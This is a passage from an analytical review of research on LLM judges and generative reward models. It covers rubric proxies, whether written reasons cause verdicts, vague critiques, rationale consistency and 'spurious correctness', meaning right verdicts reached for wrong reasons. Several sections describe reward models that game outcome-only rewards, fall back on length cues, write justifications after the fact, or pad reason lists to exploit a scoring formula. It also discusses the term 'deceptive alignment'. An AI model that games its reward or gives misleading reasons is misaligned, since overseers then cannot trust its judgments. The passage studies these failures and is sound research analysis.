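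The table gives Proxy-GRM's accuracy on VL-RewardBench after training with each of several proxies. Proxy-SFT is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of following a rubric. Proxy-RL is the same model after further reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples, rewarded only for correct verdicts.

| Proxy during training | Proxy-GRM's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no special training | 72.25 |
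| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no special training | 73.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no special training | 74.02 |
| Proxy-SFT | 75.22 |
| Proxy-RL | 73.38 |

The model trained with Proxy-SFT got about 38 more of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs right than the model trained without a proxy. Most of the gain came from general questions, where accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.5%. The parts on hallucinated answers and on reasoning improved by less than a point each. On Multimodal RewardBench, the proxy added only 0.3 points. On a third benchmark, the paper gives two scores for the model without a proxy, so the gain there is either zero or 2.4 points. When the rewards of several proxies were averaged, the best combination reached only 62.7% on VL-RewardBench, far below training without a proxy.

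The gain is evidence about the method, but 75.22% is not a leading score. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% on the same benchmark for a reward model that writes no rationales. That model was trained on 929,000 pairs, while Proxy-GRM's whole procedure used about 50,000.

After reinforcement learning, Proxy-RL was a less useful proxy than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model it was built from, although the difference is only about four pairs. Qiu and colleagues blame outcome-only training, which can produce judges that reach correct verdicts through faulty assessments. They saw the same pattern with two existing reward models, where the supervised version was the better proxy by 1.8 points.

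Another explanation is that Proxy-RL learned to overrule bad rubrics. Its reward depended only on finding the preferred answer, so when a rubric was misleading, it got more reward by ignoring the criteria and judging the answers directly. This makes it a worse proxy, even if a better judge, because a poor rubric then gets the same reward as a good one. To test this, researchers could give each proxy deliberately bad rubrics and count how often its verdict changes.

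A proxy that can already judge the pair will be right whatever the rubric contains. The published results don't include a score for Proxy-SFT without rubrics. The closest figure is for UnifiedReward-SFT, an existing reward model that did almost as well as Proxy-SFT when used as the proxy (74.98%). On VL-RewardBench, it scores 66.10% on its own and 69.86% with Proxy-GRM's rubrics. If Proxy-SFT is similar, it gets about two thirds of the pairs right without a rubric, so a correct verdict from it is weak evidence that a rubric is good.

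The training algorithm limits the harm this does. It compares seven attempts at the same pair, and if the proxy is right on all seven, each gets the same +1 and the term cancels out. So Proxy-GRM learns from this term only on pairs where the rubric changes the proxy's verdict. Subtracting the proxy's unaided result from the reward, as leakage-adjusted simulatability does, would not change training, because the same amount would be subtracted for all seven attempts. The subtraction would matter to anyone using the proxy's success rate to measure rubric quality.

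Leakage is the more serious risk. Because Proxy-GRM sees both answers, it can write a criterion that only its preferred answer meets, such as "The better answer mentions the red awning." The proxy then picks the same answer because it mentions the awning. The rubric could also name "Response 1" directly, but swapping the order of the answers before the proxy reads them would expose this. The swap would not expose a tailored criterion, so someone would have to check whether the criterion would make sense to a person who had seen only the question.

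Any model that judges reasons can be influenced in this way. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls for judges that verify a chain of reasoning instead of being persuaded by it. It adds that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right may be no better at assessing the reasoning behind it.

**Transfer to other evaluators.** Qiu and colleagues also gave finished rubrics to three models that had not helped write them. The table shows these models' accuracy on VL-RewardBench with rubrics from three sources.

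| Evaluator | Rubrics from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | From Proxy-GRM trained without a proxy | From Proxy-GRM trained with Proxy-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.89 | 52.33 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.02 | 66.37 | 66.80 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 49.00 | 67.84 | 69.86 |

The rubrics transfer, and those written after training with the proxy are the best in every row. But most of the improvement occurred without the proxy, which added between 0.4 and 2 points. Ordinary training on correct verdicts seems to have taught the model most of what makes its criteria useful to others, which is a point in favour of outcome-only training.

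### Whether written reasons cause the verdict

Reasons written after a verdict cannot have caused it. The basic prompt that Tapwal and colleagues gave their judges asked for the verdict first. They compared this prompt with Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. The judge cannot edit the notes afterwards. It scores the summaries from the notes alone and then names a winner.

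Each judge first saw swapped tags and then learned the true ones. With the basic prompt, judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction, compared with 5–22% with Proof-Before-Preference. Committing to the evidence first evidently makes verdicts more stable, but part of the effect may come from ties. On pairs of equivalent summaries, judges almost never declared a tie with the basic prompt, but did so 82–94% of the time with Proof-Before-Preference. It is unclear how much the method would stabilize verdicts on pairs with a real winner. The experiment also didn't test whether simply asking judges to reconsider would change their verdicts, and that alone might have changed many of them.

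Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) of 41 judges. The edits began to flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network, although a standard method could not read the verdict from the activations until about 91%. They also trained small classifiers on the activations of 50 judges, using a benchmark where the more polished answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time. The classifiers agreed with people 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after correction for length, position and other surface features.

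A judge can therefore encode information that points to the right answer and still choose the wrong one. If it then writes a rationale for that choice, the rationale may omit that information. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that information is present, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information. They establish the first two. They did not edit any written reasons, and a verdict that forms in the middle layers could still depend on a rationale, because those layers also process the earlier text.

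Proxy-GRM's transfer results come closer to a test of written reasons, because only the rubrics changed while the pairs stayed the same. UnifiedReward-SFT scored 49.00% with one set of rubrics and 69.86% with another, so changing the rubrics must have changed at least a fifth of its verdicts. This shows that criteria supplied from outside can steer a judge. A model's own reasons may have less effect on its verdicts, as with the student model in *SCOTT*, whose answers mostly did not depend on its rationales.

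To test this directly, a researcher could edit a judge's rationale partway through and let the judge finish. In the bicycle example, the researcher could change "B has turned the sign into scribble" to "B leaves the sign intact" and, as a control, reword a remark about the sky. If the verdict stayed with A after both edits, the remark about the sign probably wasn't needed for the choice. If only the first edit moved the verdict to B, the written reason had an effect. But the judge might then be following its own text despite what the images show, so the researcher would also have to repeat the edit with an image B in which the sign really is intact.

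## Vague critiques

When a critique makes a specific claim, such as "B has turned the sign into scribble", a researcher can reverse the claim and see whether the judge changes its verdict. This test doesn't work on a vague critique such as "A is the more polished edit", because it makes no definite claim about either image.

A critique is vague when it does not distinguish between the two outputs being compared. It may apply equally to both, as with "The notice is clear and polite", or make a claim that nothing in the outputs could refute, as with "A has a more professional feel". "B gives the wrong hour" is specific because it would be false of A and a reader can check it by looking at B.

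### Vague, short and undecided

Short critiques can be specific. "B says 10, not 9" is enough to decide between the library notices, while a hundred words on A's thoughtful structure and engaging tone may contain nothing a reader could check. A filter that removed short critiques would often remove useful ones.

A critique can honestly report a near tie without being vague. "The images differ only in the shade of green, and A's is slightly softer" is specific enough that any other difference, such as a ruined sign in one image, would refute it. "Both images are of reasonable quality", the example from PARROT's rejected rationales, also doesn't indicate a winner, but it contains no comparison that someone could repeat.

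A remark like "A is more accurate than B" is a borderline case. It could be wrong, but it doesn't specify which fact B gets wrong, so a reader would have to redo the whole comparison to check it. *R-Align* (2026) counts such remarks as vague, and its prompt for checking rationales gives "A is more detailed than B" as an example. This report also counts a comparison as vague unless it points to something in the outputs.

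Tests for other faults mostly miss vagueness. A claim checker finds nothing false in a vague remark and may discard it as an opinion before checking it. A label-recovery check passes a vague critique if it names the winner. Penalizing false statements could even make vagueness more common, since a reward model can avoid the penalty by making no definite claims. A test for vagueness needs some standard for what a critique should have mentioned.

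### Counting the human reasons a model recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, used human reasons as that standard in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues had asked people to justify their choices. Their benchmark contains 250 response pairs from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks.

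People write vague critiques too. For each pair, GPT-5 split the annotators' remarks into single points, merged duplicates and dropped anything it couldn't make concrete. For example, it discarded one annotator's remark that a response was "perfectly helpful" as subjective. The team kept pairs with three to seven points, 4.37 on average, and found the points faithful to the original remarks in 93 cases that they checked by hand.

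The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second model compares these reasons with the human ones and scores each match from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the first model's reason makes the same point as the human one, with the same key evidence. The instructions require a score of 0 for any vague description of a weakness, such as calling something illogical without saying where.

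Write s_ij for the score between human reason i and model reason j. The total for one pair of responses is the highest sum that any matching π can reach, if each reason appears in it at most once:

S = max over π of Σ s_ij

Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human reasons, |R_h|, and averaged over all N pairs:

RC = (1/N) Σ S / |R_h|

The score is the share of human reasons that the model recovers, with partial credit. The one-to-one rule prevents a single broad remark from earning credit for several human reasons. It also limits five model reasons to recovering at most five of seven human ones, so the highest possible average is slightly below perfect.

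In one published case, two models compared two continuations, A and B, of a story about characters from the manga *Naruto*. Both preferred B, as people had. The annotators had three complaints about A: it gave a dragon the same name as an existing character, it strayed from the prompt, and it barely described the planet where the story takes place. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that B "has a better plot" and "is more descriptive", which was too vague to receive any credit. It received 0.25 points for noting that A has a "Hinata dragon" without saying why this was a problem, so its consistency was 0.25/3, or about 8%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 described all three problems and scored 100%.

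### Two verdicts on an advertisement

In the paper's main example, a user asks for powerful ads for "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The request ends with "count limit 100". Response A has four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three, under a heading that promises ads of under 100 characters. People preferred B, and their remarks yielded four reasons:

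- A never mentions the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit these ads.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B. The reasons quoted from o3-mini were that B refers to the character limit in its heading, uses emoji, and labels each option clearly. None of these matches a human reason, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. o3's reasons were that at least two of A's ads are 110–120 characters long, that A omits the name, and that B meets the requirements better despite lacking the "in advance" wording. These cover every human reason except the one about hashtags, so o3 scored 3 out of 4.

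Wang, Liu and colleagues call o3-mini's justifications superficial and vague. They are superficial, but they aren't vague by the definition used here, since anyone can check whether B has a heading and labels. o3-mini's mistake was to treat B's heading as evidence that B obeyed the limit. It could have given the same reason if the slogans under that heading had been 150 characters long. A low score can therefore mean that a critique is specific about the wrong things.

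The human reasons are also open to dispute. Including hashtags, A's four slogans have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters, so o3 was right about their length. But the user wrote only "count limit 100". If that meant words, A was well within the limit, since all four slogans together have about 65 words. The paper once refers to the limit as a word count. A model that interpreted it that way would lose credit for a reasonable reading of the request.

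### Results for 19 models

Most of the 19 models tested were released within about a year of the study. All 19 picked the response that people preferred in roughly 76% to 82% of pairs, but they differed much more in the share of human reasons they recovered. The best model recovered about 40%, GPT-5 recovered 35.9%, and o3-mini recovered 20.5%, only slightly more than half of o3's share. Gemini 3 Flash also recovered a much smaller share than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar accuracy.

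Wang, Liu and colleagues call high accuracy with poor reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to protect other goals. These experiments don't test for that motive, and o3-mini's reasons look more careless than deceptive.

A score of 40% is hard to judge without knowing what a person would get. Each list of human reasons combines the remarks of several annotators, and any one of them would probably have missed some of the others' points. Scoring one annotator's reasons against the other annotators' reasons would provide a human baseline. The best models would be close to human level if people recovered 50% of each other's reasons, but far below it if people recovered 80%.

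To test whether the choice of matching model affects the results, the team repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen3 Plus. The two sets of model averages agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would be a perfect fit) and a typical difference of 0.006. The results therefore don't depend on which of these two models does the matching, but both models could still make the same mistakes and match reasons differently from how a person would.

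Wang, Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 36 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, and 45 when it compared each critique's core arguments with those of a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the number of matches rose from 24 to 42. The sample is small and the scoring formula differs, but the result suggests that models are better at comparing reasons than at judging them unaided.

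A second benchmark tested whether the rankings hold for creative writing. Other annotators compared 350 pairs of pieces, with three people judging each pair, and the team kept the 207 pairs on which all three agreed. The rankings of the nine models tested on both benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85, but most of that agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The top four on the first benchmark were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, in that order. On creative writing, the order was Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, a correlation of −0.6 among these four. The measure reliably identifies poor judges, but a small lead among good ones may not carry over to another kind of text.

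### Classes of reasons and flaw tags

Rationale consistency doesn't show what is wrong with the reasons that fail to match, so Wang, Liu and colleagues also sorted reasons into three classes. An evidence-grounded reason cites something concrete, such as the exact location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a standard without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error." A generic or stylistic reason could be given for almost any pair of responses, as in "Response B is more detailed."

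DeepSeek-R1 also checked each reason for seven flaws. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the two library notices, where A is plain and correct and B is friendly but gives the wrong hour.

| Flaw tag | Meaning | Example | Vague? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone | "B has a warmer greeting." | No |
| Generic correctness | Calls one response more correct without evidence | "A is more accurate." | Yes |
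| Generic relevance | Calls one response more relevant without pointing to content | "A stays closer to the request." | Yes |
| Single-sided praise | Praises one response without comparing it with the other | "A names the day of the closure." | Yes, because B names it too |
| Unfalsifiable | Nothing in the responses could confirm or refute it | "A would reassure any reader." | Yes |
| Non sequitur | The conclusion does not follow | "A is shorter, so its hour is right." | No |
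| Contradiction | Conflicts with another reason in the list | "Both give the right hour," after "B gives the wrong hour." | No |

Single-sided praise is only sometimes vague. "A gives the right hour" mentions only A, but it distinguishes the two notices because B gives the wrong hour. Before any training as a judge, the model that the team tracked cited evidence in 93.6% of its reasons, and 17.76% were single-sided praise. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 11% of the reasons were both, which means that most of the single-sided praise cited evidence.

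### What happens when only the verdict counts

The team trained one version of a Qwen3 model with a reward only for reaching the right verdict, and another with a reward that also depended on the reasons it gave. The table compares both with the model before training.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-grounded reasons | 93.6 | 45.4 | 98.7 |
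| Single-sided praise | 17.76 | 61.97 | 0.05 |
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.05 | 21.08 | 37.18 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.85 | 16.77 | 25.26 |

Under outcome-only training, the model's reasons became much vaguer. Criterion-grounded reasons rose from 4.8% to 32.7%, and generic or stylistic ones reached 21.8%. Remarks about style alone and unfalsifiable claims also became more common. During training, both versions chose the right response about equally often, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen little difference.

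Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that careful checking takes effort and hardly affects the reward for choosing between two answers, so the model stops doing it and relies on easier cues. They also suspect that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. The rise in one-sided praise fits this, but a list of reasons doesn't show when the model chose.

The table also shows that vagueness explains only a small part of low consistency. The untrained model cited evidence in nearly all its reasons but recovered only a quarter of the human ones. Outcome-only training halved the share of reasons grounded in evidence, but the share of human reasons recovered fell by only about a sixth. Consistency mostly measures which details a model picks out, so the classes and flaw tags are a better guide for developers who want to know how vague a reward model's reasons are.

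### Rewarding reasons and verdict together

The combined reward multiplies a score for the reasons by the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict:

reward = AP × verdict

AP stands for average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit to matches near the top of a list. At each position k where the model's reason matches a human one, it takes the share of reasons up to that point that match, written P@k. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons:

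AP = Σ P@k / |R_h|, summed over the positions k with a match

Suppose people give four reasons and the model lists five, of which the first, second and fourth match. The average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If the three matches came last, AP would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. A right verdict with no matching reasons scores 0, the same as a wrong verdict.

A model can game the formula because reasons after the last match don't lower the score. The team set no limit on the number of reasons during training, so a model could add guesses to the end of its list and occasionally gain from one. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose a measure that also penalises unmatched arguments, partly because rewarding recall alone tends to encourage this kind of gaming. The problem doesn't affect the published consistency scores, because every model had to list the same number of reasons in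 the tests. The team also used different models to match reasons in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned to write reasons that one matcher would accept.

When the team multiplied the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict, only 0.9% of rationales disagreed with their own verdicts. Adding the scores instead improved some results but raised that share to 16.5%. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict.

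The combined reward also improved accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences and avoid favoring attractive style, and on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, combined | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

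These gains are good evidence that human reasons help, but they don't show that less vagueness was the cause. The model could also learn from the reasons which flaws to look for, and that could improve its verdicts even if its writing style stayed the same. On creative writing, the combined reward raised consistency only from 23.85% to 25.26%, and with 207 test cases, this rise could be chance. The combined reward's clearer benefit there was preventing the decline that outcome-only training caused.

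The team then trained a chatbot with each version of the larger reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, its score rose from 41.12% before this training to 62.00% with the outcome-only reward model and 69.08% with the combined one. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.61%, 19.10% and 21.22%. The margins of error for the last two scores overlap, so only the creative-writing result clearly favours the combined reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a judge misses unless it checks for them.

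A later comparison was less favourable to the consistency reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained reward models with several methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% with either the consistency reward or outcome-only training. The 12-billion-parameter model averaged 66.6% with the consistency reward and 67.4% with outcome-only training. Chatbots trained using the 12-billion-parameter consistency-reward model also did slightly worse on all three tests than those trained using the outcome-only model, including 18.9% against 19.2% on creative writing.

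The comparison was uneven, though, because Li and colleagues could apply the consistency reward only to the 12,000 pairs with human reasons, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. Nearly matching a method with five times as much data is a respectable result. Training the outcome-only model on the same 12,000 pairs would show how much the reasons add. The consistency reward may also work better in larger models, since the original study used models with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

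### Good reasons that nobody listed

Rationale consistency gives no credit for a valid reason that the annotators left out. In one of the paper's cases, a user wanted a list of moves for the fighting-game character Valencia Inferno. The annotators complained that response B changed the name of the game, formatted its list inconsistently and omitted a section on unique abilities. The outcome-only model's rationale cited B's use of the word "novelists" for a list of moves and its misspelling of the character's name as "Valcia". Both errors can be verified in the text, but the model scored 0. Its rationale also cited A's inclusion of every required section as a strength, which is close to the annotators' complaint that B omitted one.

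The paper calls these critiques generic, but the remarks about spelling are specific. The model's score of 0 was much more justified in another case, where it praised a command that the annotators said was incorrect or didn't exist. Consistency doesn't distinguish between a true reason that people failed to mention and a false one, so a developer needs to read some of the low-scoring rationales before concluding that a model judges badly.

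The prompt GPT-5 used to prepare the human reasons also favoured criticism over praise. It kept only problems and errors, so remarks about the better response's strengths usually disappeared. A model trained to match such a list learns to report faults, which may partly explain the fall in single-sided praise to 0.05%. No tag covers single-sided criticism, so a model that switched from "A names the day" to "B's greeting is too long" would appear to have improved even if it still never compared the two notices.

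The flaw rates also depend on how DeepSeek-R1 applied the definitions. "A gives the right hour" could be read as single-sided praise or as an implied comparison, and a stricter reader would produce a higher rate. A few borderline cases could not explain the jump from 17.76% to 61.97%, unless DeepSeek-R1 treats the trained model's writing style differently. People could test for this by tagging a few hundred reasons from each version of the model without knowing which version wrote them.

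### Making human critiques go further

The reward needs a list of human reasons for every training pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators who already explain their choices can list their reasons with little extra work. But they acknowledge that good explanations are costly, because their benchmarks required expert annotators and several rounds of quality control, and a new language or subject would require the same.

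Li and colleagues extend supervision based on human critiques to pairs that lack them. They train one model on 12,000 pairs with human critiques to write one to five specific points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. The model doesn't see the pair's label. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. Both models can also be applied to the 48,000 pairs that have only labels. The resulting reward models averaged 69.2% and 70.3% on the seven benchmarks, about 3 points above outcome-only training. The larger model's gain came from extending the supervision to pairs without human critiques. When the team restricted it to the 12,000 pairs with them, that model's average fell to about 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training.

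Their scoring formula treats vagueness more gently than error. If a critique matches m points, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A vague mention counts as a missing point. A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had been vague about the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75. The higher score seems reasonable, because a false criticism is worse than a vague one, but it rewards a model for being vague whenever it is unsure. Rationale consistency gives both mistakes 0, so a model loses nothing by being specific.

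*ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human critiques. The reward model writes several critiques of the same input, another model turns each into a vector, and the critiques most similar to the rest earn a reward. This should discourage invented details, since a detail invented in one critique is unlikely to appear in the others. But generic critiques also resemble one another. If four critiques of the library notices say that A is clearer and more professional, and a fifth says that B gives the wrong hour, the four would score higher on similarity alone.

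## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All four generic critiques of the library notices reach the right verdict, but none mentions that B gives the wrong hour. *R-Align* calls this spurious correctness. The reward model picks the output people preferred, but its reasons either don't support that choice or leave out what led people to make it.

In the paper's example, a user tells a chatbot that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathises, then gives advice in a bulleted list. Response B explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model prefers A because bullet points are easy to scan, but the reason given in the reference rationale is A's empathy. If B had contained the list instead, the model's reasoning would have led to the wrong choice.

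### A fault that can contain the others

Almost any fault in a rationale can accompany a correct verdict. All of these invented rationales prefer notice A, as the annotator did:

- "B misspells 'Monday', so A is better" contains hallucinated content.
- "B is warmer and more welcoming. A is better" argues for the output that the human rejected.
- "A's plain style suits a library" may have been shaped to fit the label, if the same teacher would have praised B's welcoming style after being told that B won.
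- "A is more professional" is vague.
- "A is shorter, so A is better" is true and specific, but trivial.

A program that compares verdicts with labels accepts all five. Only a full contradiction is excluded, because its verdict is wrong.

*R-Align* measures spurious correctness with a meta-judge, a model that compares each rationale with a reference rationale and accepts or rejects it:

rate = right verdicts with a rejected rationale ÷ all right verdicts

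If a reward model gets 75 of 100 pairs right and the meta-judge rejects 25 of those 75 rationales, 33% of the correct verdicts have rejected rationales. Dividing by all 100 pairs would give 25%, so it matters which rate a paper reports.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this problem "deceptive alignment", a term that goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). There it describes a hypothetical model whose own objective extends beyond the current training step, which gives the model a reason to avoid being modified. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. A judge can overrate bullet points without having a hidden objective. Its poor reasons are also visible in its rationale, and it would probably make the same mistakes during and after training.

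### The guessing argument

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, their January 2026 study, that choosing between two outputs invites spurious correctness. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The verdict has only two possible values.
2. A judge that finds the deciding reason gives the right verdict.
3. A judge that doesn't find it can still guess, and about half of its guesses are right.
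4. Outcome-only training rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound judgment.

Suppose a judge finds the deciding reason in a share s of pairs and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

An accuracy of 75% means that s is only 50%. Out of 100 pairs, the judge decides 50 for good reasons and guesses on the rest, getting 25 right and 25 wrong, so a third of its 75 right verdicts are lucky. Guesses in this model are right as often as they are wrong, so even a judge with 90% accuracy would get 10% of pairs right by luck, which is one in nine of its right verdicts.

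With 1,000 possible answers, the last term becomes (1 − s)/1,000. A model with 75% accuracy must have solved almost 75% of the problems, and only about one right answer in 3,000 is a lucky guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that, to keep lucky guesses rare, developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions.

They consider the choice between two outputs essential to this kind of reward model, so they don't try to change it. But a judge could choose the best of several outputs. RewardBench 2, for example, provides one preferred output and three rejected ones for most requests. At 75% accuracy, only 11% of right verdicts would be unsupported with four options, compared with 33% with two. However, most existing preference data contain only pairs.

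*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on rewards in language models, describes how a model might exploit the fourth premise. If every route to the right answer earns the same reward, the easiest policy may be to guess or recall the answer and then write a plausible justification. Shao and colleagues had to close a similar loophole in their proof verifier.

### Cues are worse than coin tosses

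The third premise is that a judge guesses at random when it misses the deciding reason, but the judge may instead follow a cue such as length. If the longer answer is the human choice in 65% of these pairs, a judge that falls back on length needs to find the deciding reason in only 29% of them to reach 75% accuracy. At that accuracy, 62% of its right verdicts are unsupported because they rest on length alone. Accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of the judge's understanding when the cue is more reliable.

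Random guesses add noise to training, because lucky and unlucky ones roughly cancel out over many pairs. But a cue that is right 65% of the time earns more reward than a random guess, so outcome-only training can strengthen the model's reliance on it where the model has no better way to judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues mostly describe the problem as noise, but they also warn that the model may learn to exploit spurious correlations. Exploiting these correlations seems more serious, since more data would reduce the noise but not the bias.

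The argument also relies on each pair having one deciding reason, though a judge may find a good reason that no annotator listed. *R-Align* acknowledges that strict matching could penalise valid alternatives, but argues that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail its test.

### How often the reasons are flawed

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the argument by comparing two tasks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution and judged both the working and the answer. On HelpSteer3's validation set, a program checked the verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how closely the critique matched the human-written one.

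In mathematics, right answers with invalid working were extremely rare for every model tested. On HelpSteer3, the rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, the reward model by Chen and colleagues.

The contrast fits the guessing argument, but the tasks differ in more than the number of possible answers. A mathematical solution can be checked step by step even if it differs from the reference, whereas a critique has to resemble what particular annotators wrote. A better-controlled experiment would present the same mathematics problems both with a blank to fill in and with two answers to choose from. If invalid working became common only when there were two answers to choose from, the number of options would be the cause.

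The paper is also unclear about what its percentages measure. Its introduction says that 20–30% of correct predictions come with flawed critiques, but two of the three rates above are higher than 30%. Those rates are most likely shares of right verdicts, because the paper later writes this measure as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the probability of a flawed critique given a right verdict. Multiplying each rate by the model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 gives 21%, 27% and 29% of all pairs, so the introduction's figure may be a share of all pairs mislabeled as a share of correct predictions.

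These accuracies can also be used to test the coin-toss formula. The table's last column assumes that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which was almost always true according to the paper.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Right verdicts with flawed critiques, measured (%) | The same, predicted by coin tosses (%) | Accuracy when the critique is flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 21.8 | 54 |
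| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 33.6 | 24.3 | 58 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65.0 | 44.2 | 53.9 | 45 |

Without a sound critique, the models were right about half the time, much as the argument assumes. If the measured rates were instead shares of all pairs, the figures in the last column would be 59%, 63% and 56%, still not far from chance.

The last column also bears on the objection about valid alternative reasons. If many of the critiques classed as flawed gave good reasons that the annotators hadn't listed, their verdicts should have been right much more than half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, such reasons could explain the gap between 21.8% and 26.1%, but they could explain more only if its remaining guesses were right less than half the time.

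Still, the rate depends heavily on the standard used to judge the rationale. *R-Align* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 and found spurious correctness in only 12.4% of its right verdicts. For this test, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one reference rationale and checked whether the critique identified the decisive factors. This test is probably more lenient, because additional arguments don't count against the critique. That weakens *R-Align*'s reply to the objection about alternative reasons, since the low rates it relies on may partly reflect its choice of test.

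### The French Revolution example

One example in the study shows how hard it can be to call a critique flawed. A user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A names economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Response B says the revolution happened mainly because Louis XVI was a weak leader and people wanted democracy like America's.

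The reward model chose response A, as people had. It wrote that both responses were factually correct, but that A was better structured and listed several interconnected factors. According to the human critique, however, B is historically inaccurate, for instance in blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

Wang, Wang and colleagues class the model's critique as objectively incorrect, and it does contradict the human critique by stating that both responses are correct. But the two critiques partly describe the same difference. Response A gives several causes, while Response B emphasises one, and the annotator called that emphasis inaccurate. A lenient grader might give the model's critique some credit for mentioning this difference, although it describes the difference as structural.

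The paper's other example, which compares two messages to a friend who has lost a job, is meant to show a critique that is true but trivial. As printed, the reward model picks the message that the human critique faults for "toxic positivity", so its verdict appears wrong and the case doesn't illustrate spurious correctness.

### Three ways to grade a critique

To reward good reasons, a developer needs an automatic way to recognise them. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared three methods on their 49 hand-labelled critiques from HelpSteer3:

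- **Unaided meta-judging.** A model reads the request, both responses and the critique, and judges whether the critique is accurate.
- **Matching all points.** A model lists every point in the generated critique and in the human one, then measures how well the lists match.
- **Matching core points.** The model does the same, but counts only arguments strong enough to justify the choice by themselves.

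Both kinds of matching can use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the generated points that match a human one) with recall (the share of the human points that the critique found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows how often each method agreed with the hand labels, using F1 for both kinds of matching.

| Grading model | Unaided (%) | All points (%) | Core points (%) |
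|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

With only 49 critiques, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5-mini is about 36% to 63% when it judges unaided and about 73% to 93% when it matches core points. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that matching core points works better than matching all points is much weaker. Core points led by four critiques for GPT-5-mini and three for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with all points.

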